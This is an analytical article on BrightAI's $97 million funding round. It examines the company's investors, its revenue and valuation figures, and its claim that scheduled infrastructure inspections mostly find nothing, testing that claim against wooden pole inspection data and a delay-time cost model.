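# BrightAI's $97 million funding round and the plan to monitor old infrastructure with AI sensors and robots

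## The funding round and what BrightAI does

BrightAI, a company in Palo Alto, California, monitors pipes, power poles, gas compressors and other industrial equipment with AI sensors, inspection robots and drones. On 18 November 2026 it announced that it had raised $97 million from investors. Most of its customers run or service power grids, water networks and oil and gas sites. Such companies have long sent crews to check equipment at set intervals, and BrightAI wants to replace many of those visits with continuous measurement. Its founder and chief executive, Alex Hawkinson, also claims that this technology can be added to existing infrastructure without rebuilding all of it first.

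### The investors

Smith Point Capital, the investment firm of Keith Block, a former co-chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, led the round. The firm backs growth-stage companies, which already have a product and sales. Cobalt Capital, Marlinspike Partners, Zero Infinity Partners and the energy company GE Vernova also invested, as Lichtenberg reported in *‘The Romans are laughing at us’* (2026), a *Fortune* article that draws on an interview with Hawkinson. So did three earlier backers, Khosla Ventures, Inspired Capital and Upfront Ventures. The round brings BrightAI's total funding to $184 million. A person familiar with the deal put the company's valuation at $750 million.

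Two details in the press coverage need correcting. Lichtenberg lists Marlinspike separately from the existing backers, but a firm of that name had already joined the previous round, according to the July 2025 press release on BrightAI's news page (BrightAI, 2026). EconoTimes' *BrightAI Secures $97 Million to Expand Industrial Monitoring Globally* (2026) calls the new round a "Series A", the usual name for a startup's first large round after its seed money. BrightAI had already raised its Series A in July 2025, when Khosla Ventures and Inspired Capital led a $51 million investment. BrightAI announced its seed round in November 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *BrightAI raises $15M for its AI-powered infrastructure optimization platform* (2024). The company has thus announced three rounds in two years, each much larger than the one before.

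GE Vernova is the most interesting investor on the list because it was a customer first. It has about 75,000 employees and three main divisions, Power, Wind and Electrification, and it plans to use BrightAI's technology more widely in all three, according to Chaturvedi (2026) in *BrightAI Raises $97 Million in Funding Led by Smith Point Capital*. A company with that many engineers, which has tried the product on its own equipment, is better placed to judge it than a fund that has seen a demonstration. But GE Vernova now also gains when BrightAI's value rises, so its praise for the technology will count for less than the same praise from a customer with no shares.

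GE Vernova also sells its own inspection software. GE Vernova (2024) announced an AI product for energy companies called Autonomous Inspection, the same name BrightAI uses for its robots and drones. GE Vernova still buys from BrightAI, which suggests that BrightAI has something GE Vernova's own software lacks, although a stake in a possible rival could also be a cheap hedge. In a footnote to the announcement, GE Vernova cautioned that its results came from one pilot customer and that others might see different ones. The same caution applies to most of what vendors in this business publish, including BrightAI.

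The company plans to spend the money on more deployments, more staff, and offices and field operations in Europe and Asia. Nearly 60% of its target market is outside North America, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *BrightAI raises $97M to put AI sensors and robots on pipes*, a report for the technology site The Next Web. Expanding is slower and more expensive for BrightAI than for a company that sells only software, because someone has to attach the sensors to the equipment on site.

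### From a flooded cabin to the power grid

BrightAI's origin goes back to a burst pipe. In February 2011, Hawkinson and his family arrived at their Colorado house for a ski trip and found that the pipes had burst earlier that winter, the basement had flooded and parts of the house were rotting. "I couldn't stand that I didn't know that had happened," he told Mangalindan (2013), in *A digital maestro for every object in the home*. According to Lichtenberg, the pipes froze after the power went out at the house, a cabin in the remote mountain town of Leadville.

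Hawkinson built a sensor that would alert him the next time. Some months later he thought of a single platform that would let all the connected devices in a home communicate, and in early 2012 he founded SmartThings to make it. About 5,600 people backed the product with a total of $1.2 million on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. For $200, a buyer got a hub and three sensors for things like power outlets, light switches and door locks. Samsung bought the company in 2014, for around $200 million according to EMEA Tribune's *Physical AI startup BrightAI bootstraps to $80M in revenue*.

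Hawkinson left SmartThings in 2018 to work out where connected devices could do the most good, and in 2019 he started BrightAI with Nathan Hanks, Douglas Burman and Robert Parker. He chose infrastructure a year later, during the pandemic, when he began to ask which services modern life could not do without. The company funded itself for its first four years, without venture capital.

He says he "wasn't from infrastructure". He learned the field by going out with crews, once into a sewer in a hard hat, and by asking technicians how often they drove out to a site and found nothing to fix. They told him it happened very often. It is unclear how much of the SmartThings experience carries over. A householder who gets a mistaken leak alert only has to phone the neighbours, but a utility has thousands of poles or miles of pipe, and each mistaken alert may tie up a crew and a truck for half a day.

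### The terms, with the cabin as the example

In this industry, an *asset* is one piece of equipment that an operator must maintain, such as a pole, a pump, a compressor or the burst water pipe in the cabin wall.

Suppose the family asks a neighbour to look in every second Saturday. This is *scheduled inspection*, which means sending people to check an asset at fixed intervals, whatever its condition. Nearly every trip is unnecessary because the floor is dry. If the pipe bursts the day after a visit, the water runs for thirteen days until the next one.

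Now suppose the family clips a thermometer to the pipe. It transmits a reading every few minutes, and the neighbour drives over only when the temperature nears freezing. This is *condition monitoring*, which means measuring an asset's state continuously or often and sending people when the measurements show they are needed. Clipping the thermometer to the old pipe is a *retrofit*, which means adding equipment to an existing asset without replacing it. Tearing out the pipe and laying a new one behind better insulation would be rebuilding.

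A thermometer with an alarm set at two degrees doesn't need AI, and industry has used such alarms for decades. *Physical AI* is AI that senses or acts on the physical world through sensors, robots, drones or wearable devices. The cabin would have physical AI if a model learned how this pipe cools on a winter night and raised the alarm when a drop didn't fit the pattern, hours before the temperature reached two degrees.

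The cabin also shows the limits of monitoring. A thermometer doesn't strengthen the pipe. It can save the house only if the alert gets out and somebody can reach Leadville before the ice splits the metal. In 2011 the alert might well not have got out, because the trouble began with a power cut, which would have disabled a sensor that ran on mains power or sent its readings through a router that did. BrightAI's sensors run on batteries and analyse their readings on the spot, which solves part of this problem, but an alert to somebody far away still needs a working connection.

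### The pitch

Lichtenberg divides Hawkinson's pitch to investors into three parts. The first is to replace scheduled human inspections with sensors and AI that monitor infrastructure continuously. Hawkinson keeps a collection of Roman artifacts at the company's robot demonstration centre, accompanied by the line "The Romans are laughing at us." He argues that the Romans sent technicians out on a schedule to check their roads, and that utilities and pipeline operators still work this way. The comparison has some historical basis. Frontinus, whom the emperor Nerva put in charge of Rome's water supply in the late first century, wrote a treatise on the aqueducts in which he worried about leaks in underground channels, illegal taps and tree roots in the masonry, all problems a water utility would recognise today.

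The Roman comparison is too sweeping as a description of modern industry. BrightAI complains on its website that "rule-based alarms" often go off only after the damage has begun, so at least some operators have alarms. Many also have control systems that collect readings from pumps and valves around the clock, and *The Stateful Platform*, BrightAI's page about its software, advertises that the software can work alongside them. The comparison suits a wooden pole or a buried pipe, which typically carries no instruments, much better than it suits a gas compressor. For equipment that already has instruments, BrightAI has to show that its AI catches faults the existing alarms miss, which is harder than showing that a sensor is better than nothing.

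In the announcement that Stanciuc quotes, Hawkinson says this should happen now because "Physical AI has finally become reliable enough to work in the field." The first part of the pitch depends on that claim, because an operator can safely cancel a visit only if the sensor would have found what the visitor would have found.

The second part is to cut waste, which BrightAI puts at more than $7 trillion a year worldwide. Its July 2025 press release gives some idea of what it counts as waste, with figures for the United States: over 6 billion gallons of treated water lost to leaks every day, power outages that cost the economy more than $150 billion a year, and another $50 billion in industrial downtime from equipment failures. Almost all of these losses come from things breaking. Operators also spend money on visits that find nothing, but saving on those visits can work against preventing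 failures. An operator who cuts back on visits before the sensors have proved reliable will save on labour but may have more failures.

The third part is the data. Sensors that stay on equipment for years would produce a continuous record of how pipes, poles and pumps wear out, which, according to Lichtenberg's summary, is a kind of data that has never existed. BrightAI uses its customers' readings to train what it calls foundation models, general-purpose models that it applies to many kinds of equipment, and it claims that each new deployment improves the whole system. This would appeal to an investor because a competitor could copy a sensor in a year or two but could not go back and collect ten years of readings.

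It is harder to say how much the record will be worth. A model needs examples of failed assets to learn what failure looks like, and these are rare in any well-run network. If the monitoring works, they will become rarer still, because when a crew repairs a pump at the first warning, there is no record of how it would have failed. It is also unclear how much a model can learn about one kind of equipment from data on another. BrightAI's named customers include Kodiak Gas Services, which monitors compressors, and Pelsis Group, which uses the technology to count insects in food and drug factories. Data from insect traps is presumably of very little use to a model that monitors steel equipment.

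### What the company sells

BrightAI has three product lines. The first, the Stateful Sticker, is a battery-powered sensor that a technician sticks onto a pole, pipe, compressor or tank. The second, described in BrightAI's *Autonomous Inspection*, is AI software and sensor heads for drones, ground robots and robots that travel inside pipes. The third is a wearable device or phone app that gives technicians spoken and written instructions during a repair and, according to BrightAI's *Workforce Wearables & Copilots*, documents every step automatically. A software platform, Stateful, combines the data from all three with the operator's existing records.

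Only the stickers do condition monitoring in the strict sense. A drone inspects a power line only when the operator decides to send it. Osmose Utilities Services, a contractor that inspects and repairs utilities' poles, has pilots fly drones past the poles while BrightAI's models check for decay, holes and cracked insulators. This may well be quicker and safer than sending a person up each pole, and it may find more, but it is still inspection, and the poles go unmonitored between flights. BrightAI describes its business as continuous monitoring, but that description fits only the stickers.

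All three lines work with equipment the customer already has. The sticker goes onto the old pole, the sensor heads fit compatible drones and robots the customer owns, and Stateful connects to the existing control system. "I think we can retrofit the current world," Hawkinson told Lichtenberg. "You don't need to rebuild everything from the ground up."

The timing helps him. Stanciuc notes that American utilities are waiting years for new transformers and turbines while data centres add to the demand for power, and that they plan to spend $1.4 trillion on the grid by 2030. An operator who cannot get a new transformer before 2029 has good reason to want early warning of trouble in the old one. Still, the remark is easy to agree with, because hardly anyone proposes to rebuild "everything". It is more useful to debate which assets can safely stay in service longer if they are monitored, and which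 are too deteriorated for monitoring to help, such as a rotted pole that the utility must replace even if a sensor detects the rot.

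## What the company's figures show: revenue, deployments and valuation

BrightAI is private and does not publish accounts, so outsiders have to judge its size from press releases, interviews with Hawkinson and two valuations from unnamed sources. Some press figures, especially those for revenue, are much more flattering than the company's own.

### Revenue

In November 2024, SiliconANGLE wrote that BrightAI reportedly earned more than $80 million a year from its customers. Eight months later, SiliconANGLE's *BrightAI raises $51M to ease infrastructure maintenance with AI* (2025) put the company's "annualized revenue" above $100 million. Annualized revenue is normally a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year.

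On its website, however, the company called the $80 million "lifetime revenue", and in a press release of 5 June 2025 BrightAI (2025) announced that it had passed $100 million in lifetime revenue. Lifetime revenue is everything a company has ever taken in, so it can be several times annual revenue and keeps rising even if sales shrink. The confusion is understandable because the headline of the June release left out the word "lifetime". In the next release, in July, BrightAI (2025) again left it out and wrote only of "surpassing $100 million in revenue".

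The two lifetime totals allow a rough estimate of annual revenue. BrightAI publicised the first on 20 November 2024 and the second 197 days later. The total rose by about $20 million in that time, or about $37 million a year (20 × 365 ÷ 197).

The estimate is rough because both totals are round numbers, and BrightAI may have passed either one some time before announcing it. The rate would be about $24 million a year if the company reached $80 million as early as August 2024, and about $50 million if it reached $100 million by the middle of April 2025. Even the higher rate is only half the figure in the press. Reading the $80 million as annual revenue also conflicts with the June announcement. At that rate, BrightAI would have added about $43 million in those 197 days, bringing its lifetime revenue to at least $123 million.

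Annual revenue of $37 million would still be respectable. BrightAI took about five years to earn its first $80 million, an average of $16 million a year, so the business had evidently been growing.

BrightAI has not published how this revenue was split between hardware, custom projects and subscriptions. In a 2022 interview on the company's website, Hawkinson described building "custom platforms" for traditional businesses. Investors pay far more for revenue from monitoring subscriptions, which comes in every year, than for one-time revenue from custom work.

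BrightAI does not seem to have published a revenue figure for 2026. *Featured News*, the company's list of its announcements, runs to June 2026 and has no revenue milestone after the $100 million one. EconoTimes's account of the November round gave the number of sites but no revenue. If revenue had stayed at $37 million a year, lifetime revenue would have passed $150 million around October 2026, early enough to be included in the announcement. Private companies often don't publish their revenue, so the lack of a figure is only weak evidence that growth has been slow.

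### Sites, sensors and endpoints

BrightAI has been more forthcoming about how widely customers use its products, but it has changed the unit several times.

| Date | Count | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | over 25,000 | infrastructure sites | BrightAI |
| November 2024 | more than 250,000 | sensors | EMEA Tribune |
| July 2025 | over 50,000 | locations | BrightAI |
| July 2025 | more than 250,000 | assets | SiliconANGLE |
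| April 2026 | more than 50,000 | AI endpoints | BrightAI |
| November 2026 | more than 50,000 | sites | Stanciuc |
| November 2026 | hundreds of thousands | assets | EconoTimes |

If "sites" and "locations" mean the same thing, the count doubled in the eight months to July 2025 and has shown no clear change in the sixteen months since. Growth may have continued, because "more than 50,000" is a minimum that could describe 51,000 sites or 95,000. But the count probably has not doubled again, although BrightAI had $51 million of new money to spend, because a company raising money would very likely have announced reaching 100,000.

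BrightAI's revenue could have grown a good deal while its number of sites stood still, if the company has turned from small sites to large ones. A site can be a home with an air conditioner, a food factory with insect traps or a field of gas compressors, and these are worth very different amounts. At $37 million a year, BrightAI was earning between $740 and $1,480 per site, depending on whether it had 50,000 sites or 25,000. That looks more like the price of monitoring an air conditioner than of monitoring a compressor station. GE Vernova, the oil and gas producer Diamondback Energy, and Kodiak Gas Services, the customers Stanciuc names in November 2026, would fit a move to larger sites.

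It is unclear what the April 2026 figure of 50,000 endpoints counts. An endpoint is normally a single device, and a site can have several. BrightAI was already counting ten sensors for every site in 2024, so the figure cannot include all the sensors. It may count what SiliconANGLE calls AI edge hubs, the small computers that run AI models on site. If so, the figure is close to the number of sites either by coincidence or because each site has about one hub.

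None of the counts separates paying sites from trials, or sensors that still transmit from those with flat batteries. The figure of fifty thousand sites is evidence that many customers agreed to have the equipment installed, but it doesn't measure how accurate the equipment is or how many faults it caught.

### How much money BrightAI has raised

The published funding totals differ by an unexplained $9 million. BrightAI reported in a July 2025 release that it had raised $78 million in total. The new $97 million brings that to $175 million, but Stanciuc and Lichtenberg both report $184 million.

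BrightAI's earlier reported total of $78 million had a similar gap, since the $15 million seed round and $51 million Series A add up to $66 million. Altogether, the announced rounds leave about $21 million of the $184 million total unaccounted for. Exa's *How Much Did BrightAI Raise?* (2026), an automatically updated funding page, attributes the full $184 million to three rounds whose listed amounts add up to $163 million. Nasdaq Private Market's *BrightAI Stock*, a page from a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists the same three rounds, with a seed round of $14 million, and doesn't explain the difference either.

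Companies often raise money between rounds without announcing it, for example through convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares. They may also include ordinary loans in a funding total. Either would explain the $9 million, and the founders' own money might explain part of the earlier $12 million, but this is guesswork. The $9 million is small next to the total and would matter mainly if it were debt, which BrightAI would have to repay.

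Nasdaq Private Market lists the $97 million round as "Series A-2", which suggests that EconoTimes shortened the label when it called the round a Series A, rather than confusing it with the 2025 round. The label matters much less to investors than the share price, which seems to have risen steeply.

It is also uncertain how long the money will last. BrightAI's news list includes a December 2025 item about a plan to hire more than 1,000 workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. If each worker cost $150,000 a year, 1,000 of them would cost $150 million a year, about one and a half times the whole round. BrightAI would have to hire them slowly, earn much more than it did in early 2025, or raise money again soon.

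### The valuation

Bloomberg's *Khosla, Pritzker's Inspired Capital Back AI for Power Systems, Pest Control Startup* reported in July 2025 that the Series A valued BrightAI at around $300 million. Sixteen months later, Lichtenberg reported a valuation of $750 million. Each figure came from one unnamed person familiar with the company or the deal, who may well have seen the contract but may also have wanted the number to look good. BrightAI has not confirmed either figure.

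If both are right, the valuation rose two and a half times. Some of that increase is the new cash. A "post-money" valuation includes the sum investors have just put in, so if the $750 million is post-money, they valued the existing business at $653 million and bought about 13% of the company. The shareholders could not all sell their shares for a total of $750 million, because that figure comes from multiplying the number of shares by the price of the newest ones, which usually carry extra rights, such as being paid first if someone buys the company at a low price.

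The mix-up over revenue changes how expensive BrightAI looks. If the company had earned $100 million a year in 2025, investors would have paid seven and a half times revenue, which is moderate for a fast-growing technology company. Against $37 million a year, they paid about twenty times revenue. Neither ratio is quite fair, since revenue has presumably grown since then. In July 2025 the valuation was about eight times estimated revenue, and for that ratio to hold now, BrightAI would have to be earning about $92 million a year. The investors in the new round will have seen the actual figure, but outsiders can't tell whether revenue has grown very fast at an apparently steady number of sites or investors have become more hopeful about the future.

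Vinod Khosla, whose firm co-led the Series A, told Bloomberg that remote infrastructure such as pipelines and power poles attracts far less competition than most AI markets, and that businesses there are "harder to displace once established". It is plausible that they are hard to displace, since a utility that has fixed thousands of stickers to its poles will not want to replace them with a rival's. His claim about competition is more doubtful. Bloomberg also mentions AiDash, which uses satellite images to help utilities prevent wildfires, and EMEA Tribune lists startups that monitor concrete or construction waste. GE Vernova sells its own inspection software. The field may still be less crowded than office software.

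### Who the customers are

BrightAI earned its first $80 million from seven large enterprises in six industries, according to EMEA Tribune. SiliconANGLE reported six customers, possibly confusing the number of customers with the number of industries. Seven customers would average more than $11 million each over the company's life. Losing an average customer would have cost BrightAI about a seventh of its income, and losing the largest presumably more. The company has since added well-known customers, but it has not published how much revenue each customer provides.

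BrightAI found these early customers largely through private equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money, try to make them more profitable and then sell them. TBPN Digest's *BrightAI raises $51M to deploy AI-powered monitoring* (2025), a summary of an interview with Hawkinson, attributes the early growth almost entirely to such firms. Hawkinson said they own most of the service companies that maintain American infrastructure, hold them for five to seven years and set explicit targets for profit growth. The summary is not reliable in every detail, since it also states that BrightAI reached $100 million before taking outside money, but Hawkinson's account of the sales strategy fits the customer list.

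The strategy makes sense because a private equity owner gains twice from a saving. Suppose a pole inspection contractor cuts its costs by $2 million a year and a buyer will pay ten times annual profit. The owner keeps the extra $2 million each year until it sells the company, then receives $20 million more for it. A private equity owner will also decide faster than a public water authority and can recommend the product to the other companies it owns.

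BrightAI's customer page, *One platform. Global impact*, shows the logos of the investment firms EQT and New Mountain Capital beside those of Osmose, Azuria, Kodiak, Pelsis and Latham, but does not explain the connections. EQT has been an owner of Kodiak and of Osmose, the pole contractor, and New Mountain Capital has been an owner of Azuria, which repairs water pipes. These three are among BrightAI's best-known customers, and their ties to two investment firms make them weaker evidence of demand than three companies that had each found BrightAI on their own. Each still had to decide that the product was worth installing.

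Latham, which makes swimming pools, has a similar background. Its shares trade publicly, but according to Latham Group's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the private equity firm Pamplona is one of its principal stockholders and nominated four of its nine directors. A biography of Hawkinson published by Founder Lodge (2024), a website that tracks startup funding, lists him as a board member of both Latham and Pelsis. The biography is undated, and he may have left either board since. But if he sat on both boards when the companies became customers, he had much easier access to them than an ordinary salesman would. BrightAI cannot count on such access in Europe and Asia.

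Selling to private equity has another drawback. An owner who plans to sell in five years wants savings within that time, and cancelling inspections saves money immediately. Pipes and poles last for decades, and a fault that the sensors miss may not cause a failure until someone else owns the company. A contractor that renews its subscription has evidently saved money, but it may be too early to know whether its customers' equipment is any safer. Several renewals by a utility that has to rely on its own poles for forty years would be better evidence of that.

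Hawkinson has also said that BrightAI might one day buy and run infrastructure itself in fields where operators are slow to act on the savings. For now it works with the operators. Buying assets would take far more capital than $97 million and would make BrightAI a competitor to some of its customers, who might then hesitate to share their data.

GE Vernova's investment suggests instead a market among large industrial companies that choose their own suppliers. The investment carries some weight because GE Vernova is also a customer, but BrightAI has not disclosed its size. At a valuation of $750 million, $5 million would buy less than 1% of the company, and that is a small sum for such a large manufacturer. A customer may also invest for reasons unrelated to performance, such as keeping a small supplier in business or getting earlier access to new products. When a customer is also a shareholder,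 some of the money it invests can come back to it as payment for goods, or the other way round, so an outsider cannot tell how much it would have bought without the stake. The best test will be whether GE Vernova's rivals also buy from BrightAI.

### Other physical AI rounds in 2026

BrightAI's $97 million round is mid-sized by the year's standards. Formic, which is expanding from single-task robots to general-purpose ones, raised about half as much in October (Evertiq, *US startup Formic raises $50 million to scale Physical AI*, 2026). In September Lyte, which develops perception technology for robots, raised $165 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion (Dotson, *Lyte raises $165M at $1.6B valuation to bring accurate perception to robots*, 2026). At the top of the range, NEURA Robotics announced a round of "up to" $1.4 billion in June, without making clear how much of the money it had received.

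Lyte's investors bought about 10% of the company, compared with about 13% for BrightAI's, at more than twice BrightAI's valuation. The lower valuation doesn't make BrightAI a bargain, because it is a different kind of investment. The other three are all robotics companies, and investors in general-purpose robots are betting on a market that could be enormous but barely exists yet. BrightAI sells mostly to companies that already have a maintenance budget, so its potential market is smaller, but with at least $100 million of past sales it has less risk of finding no buyers. The industrial manufacturers Bosch and Schaeffler took part in NEURA's round, much as GE Vernova did in BrightAI's, so industrial companies seem willing to buy stakes in physical AI well beyond BrightAI.

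BrightAI announced its round in a bad month for AI shares. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported that month in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*. Investors and startups usually agree on a price weeks or months before they announce it. If BrightAI and its investors did so in September or October, the $750 million valuation reflects the market before the fall and doesn't show whether the investors stayed confident while others sold.

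## Why most scheduled inspections find nothing

Hawkinson argues against scheduled inspections largely because, he says, most trips find nothing wrong. Published results for wooden power poles suggest that he is right. But this doesn't show that the trips are a mistake, because an operator can save money by paying for inspections even when most of them find nothing.

### The claim and its versions

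Hawkinson's figure for how often crews find nothing varies. Stanciuc reports that it was more than half of scheduled inspections in BrightAI's November announcement. In the *Fortune* interview, Hawkinson spoke of 50% to 70% and of two trips in three. The highest figure comes from his July 2025 interview. According to TBPN Digest's summary, technicians find nothing to fix on 50% of trips in the most efficient industries BrightAI works with, and on 90% in others. In his *Fortune* commentary, reposted by QOSHE as *Your essential services are one surprise failure away from disruption* (2026), he claims that in many industries "more than half of truck rolls are unnecessary". This claim is broader than one about inspections, because a truck roll is any trip by a crew, including repairs and emergency calls.

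The 50% to 70% figure comes from the conversations with technicians that Hawkinson described to Lichtenberg. These conversations are a weak basis for a percentage because he has not published how many people he asked, and technicians probably remember a long drive to a healthy pump better than a routine repair.

BrightAI's claims about spending are easy to confuse with its claim about visits. The company tells oil and gas operators that the industry wastes 50% of its maintenance budgets on ineffective tasks. In its seed round announcement, BrightAI (2024) wrote that 50% to 80% of infrastructure operating costs are tied to labour and truck rolls "just to assess conditions". At 80%, only a fifth of operating costs would be left for energy, materials and all repairs, which is hard to believe. Neither figure follows from the share of visits that find nothing, since a company could find nothing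 on two visits in three and still spend very little on inspection.

### How crews inspect a wooden pole

Wooden poles allow the best independent check because utilities and their contractors publish what inspectors find. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Utility Pole Maintenance and Upgrades* (2024) estimates that about 130 million of the country's roughly 180 million utility poles are wooden, so Hawkinson's count of 150 million is somewhat high. His estimate that they are inspected every 8 to 10 years is closer. The Rural Utilities Service's *Wood Pole Inspection and Maintenance* (2013), a federal guide for rural electric cooperatives, recommends reinspecting poles every 8 years where wood decays fastest and every 12 where it decays slowest. Dominion Energy checks most of its poles every 12 years and some as often as every 6, according to its *Wooden Distribution Pole Inspections*.

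According to the federal guide, an inspector starts by looking over the pole, crossarm and hardware. This catches a split top or a loose wire but misses most decay, which is underground or inside the wood. Next the inspector sounds the pole, striking it with a hammer from the ground up to as high as possible. Solid wood gives a crisp sound and makes the hammer rebound, while a rotten pocket sounds dull. The inspector may then bore into the pole with a 3/8-inch drill, feel for a drop in resistance and examine the shavings.

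The most thorough inspection method is to dig around the base of the pole. Southern pines make up about 85% of the poles on the systems the agency finances, and they usually rot from the outside in, just below the ground. By the time an inspector can find a hollow above ground with a hammer or drill, the wood below is likely to be in very bad shape. The inspector removes the soil around the pole to a depth of 18 inches, scrapes the surface, cuts away rotten wood and measures whether enough is left to hold the load. The inspector then applies fresh preservative and refills the hole.

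One inspector can check 150 to 200 poles a week. Florida Power & Light expects to pay $361 per inspection, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. At that price, one inspector's weekly work would cost about $63,000, so the figure very likely includes much more than the inspector's time. Even so, one $361 inspection every ten years costs only $36 a year per pole, and a sensor would have to cost less than that per year to pay for itself through saved inspections alone.

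### What the inspectors find

Inspectors call a pole a "reject" when decay or damage has left it too weak to meet the safety code. Pope's *Wood Pole Survivor Rates by Decay Hazard Zone* has the largest count, covering about 751,000 American poles that the contractor Osmose inspected between 1988 and 1999. More recent counts come from FECA, the association of Florida's electric cooperatives, and from BriefGlance's *Consumers Energy Triples Pole Inspections to Fortify Grid, Cut Costs*, a summary of a Michigan utility's programme.

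| Inspections | Poles inspected | Rejected or needing prompt action | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osmose, first inspection, 1988–99 | 464,260 | 9.6% | Pope |
| Osmose, repeat inspection, 1988–99 | 286,899 | 1.9% | Pope |
| A Florida cooperative, 2023 | 17,250 | 0.65% | FECA |
| Choctawhatchee Electric Cooperative, Florida, 2023 | 6,284 | 3.7% | FECA |
| Consumers Energy, Michigan, 2025 | 50,000 | 7.4% | BriefGlance |

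The two Osmose rates are averages over five climate zones, weighted by number of poles. In every row, more than 90% of inspections found a pole that could be left as it was for now. By this measure, Hawkinson's "more than half" greatly understates the share.

The result depends heavily on what counts as finding nothing, though. Osmose's inspectors also recorded poles that had some decay but were still strong enough to stay up. If these count as findings, 62% to 82% of first inspections found nothing, depending on the climate zone, as did 75% to 95% of repeat inspections. They probably should count, because the Rural Utilities Service considers finding them the main economic benefit of inspecting. A crew that finds decay early can treat the pole and keep it in service longer.

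The share of inspections that find nothing also depends on whether one counts poles or trips. If an inspector checks 35 poles a day and 1.9% of poles, scattered at random, are rejects, the inspector would find at least one reject on about half of all days. An operator could then say that 98% of inspections find nothing, counting poles, or that about 50% do, counting daily trips. Hawkinson has not explained which way his technicians were counting.

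A visit to a sound pole can still be useful. The federal guide recommends applying fresh preservative whenever an inspector digs around a pole that is sound or only mildly decayed, because all treated poles eventually lose their resistance to decay. Pope credits this treatment with the steep drop in rejected poles between first and repeat inspections. That probably gives the treatment too much credit, since the first inspection had already weeded out the worst poles. Osmose, where Pope worked, also sells the treatment. A sensor can't apply preservative, so an operator who cancelled the visit would have to give up the treatment or send someone anyway.

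### The warning period

An inspection can prevent a failure only if the fault is detectable beforehand. The *warning period* is the time between when a fault becomes detectable and when the asset fails. Engineers call it the P-F interval, for "potential failure" and "functional failure", or the delay time. If a pole's decay becomes detectable eight years before the pole would snap, an inspector who comes every six years and knows how to find decay will always catch it in time. If a pump bearing starts to vibrate three weeks before it seizes, an annual inspection will miss the warning about 94% of the time.

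How much warning a fault gives depends on the inspection method and the climate. Digging reveals rot in a southern pine pole well before tapping it with a hammer does. According to the Rural Utilities Service, an untreated pole would fail within two or three years in the Gulf States but might last five to ten in drier, colder places.

For many kinds of equipment, replacing each asset shortly before it wears out is a poor substitute for inspecting it. F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines found this in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), a study of aircraft maintenance that the US Department of Defense commissioned in 1974, according to AVweb's *The Savvy Aviator #47*. For each kind of component, they plotted the chance that a unit that had survived to a given age would fail in the next interval.

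Engineers had expected the risk of failure to rise towards the end of a component's life. In the "bathtub curve", the risk is high for new parts, low in the middle and high again for old ones. According to Reliamag's *The Six Failure Patterns*, only 4% of the items followed this curve, and 89% had no age at which failure became much more likely. In the most common pattern, the risk was highest just after installation, so replacing a working part could do harm. Nowlan and Heap concluded, in a passage quoted by the engineering reference site WBDG, that maintenance based only on a maximum age would have "little or no effect on the failure rate".

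These findings are evidence against overhauling parts by age, but not against scheduled inspection. If age doesn't predict failure, somebody or something has to look for signs of the fault itself. Reliabilityweb's *Questioning machine repair* notes that engineers commonly label the patterns without wear-out "random". The label can mislead, because a bearing may fail at an unpredictable age and still vibrate for weeks beforehand.

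Unlike aircraft components, poles are more likely to fail inspection as they get older. In the zone where wood decays fastest, Osmose's first inspections rejected 2% of poles aged about 25, 15% of those aged about 35 and 41% of those aged about 45. Osmose found that rejections kept rising after age 30 in all five zones, which is hard to reconcile with the federal guide's claim that poles which survive to 30 have enough preservative left to protect them "indefinitely". A utility that knows the age of its poles can therefore avoid some visits, even without sensors, by inspecting young poles less often than old ones.

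### The cheapest interval between visits

Operational researchers use the *delay-time model* to decide how often to inspect. Suppose an asset develops faults at random, averaging r a year. The warning period between a fault appearing and causing a failure is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1/m years, so an existing fault is equally likely to cause a failure on any day, however long it has been there. An inspector visits every T years and finds every fault present, and a crew repairs them immediately. Each visit costs c. A fault that causes a failure before the next visit costs D more than a planned repair, and the crew that responds repairs only that fault.

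A fault that arises a time s before the next visit will still be waiting for the inspector with probability exp(-ms). Averaging over the whole interval gives the share of faults that inspectors catch in time:

(1 - exp(-mT)) / (mT)

The rest become failures, so visits and excess failure costs together come to

c/T + Dr × [1 - (1 - exp(-mT)) / (mT)]

a year. Planned repairs don't appear because the operator pays for a repair in any case. A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the total is lowest at the T that solves

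1 - exp(-mT)(1 + mT) = cm/(Dr)

Take an asset that develops one fault a year on average, with an average warning period of one year. A visit costs $1,000, and a failure costs $10,000 more than a planned repair. The right-hand side is then 0.1, and the best interval is about 0.53 years, a little over six months. The number of faults waiting at each visit follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.41, so the chance of finding none is exp(-0.41), or 66%. Other intervals give these results:

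| Time between visits | Visits that find nothing | Faults that become failures | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 4% | $12,400 |
| 3 months | 80% | 12% | $5,150 |
| 0.53 years (cheapest) | 66% | 22% | $4,125 |
| 1 year | 53% | 37% | $4,680 |
| 2 years | 42% | 57% | $6,180 |

Under the cheapest policy, about two in three visits find nothing, and more than a fifth of faults still become failures. A manager who considered only how many visits find nothing might send the inspector every two years. That would cut the share of visits that find nothing to 42% but raise the yearly cost by half. With no inspections, the asset would cost $10,000 a year.

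Hawkinson first assumed, according to Lichtenberg, that operators were scheduling inspections badly. He now describes an equilibrium in which operators can't afford the labour to send crews more often, but something would break catastrophically if they sent them less often. He still calls the trips that find nothing "unnecessary", which is true only in hindsight, because nobody knew before the visit which assets were healthy.

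That the example agrees with his "two in three" is no evidence for his figure, because other inputs give other shares. If a failure cost $100,000 more than a planned repair, the best interval would be just under eight weeks, and 87% of visits would find nothing. This casts doubt on the idea in the July 2025 summary that industries with 50% empty trips are the most efficient. An industry with 90% empty trips may be just as well run but have more to lose from a failure.

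The same reasoning can justify the very low reject rates for poles. Suppose inspectors come every ten years and reject 1.9% of poles, and decay gives ten years' warning on average, which is a guess. The ten-year interval is then the cheapest if a failure costs about $45,000 more than a planned replacement, or about 125 times the $361 cost of an inspection. That seems high for a pole that falls into a field and very low for one that starts a wildfire.

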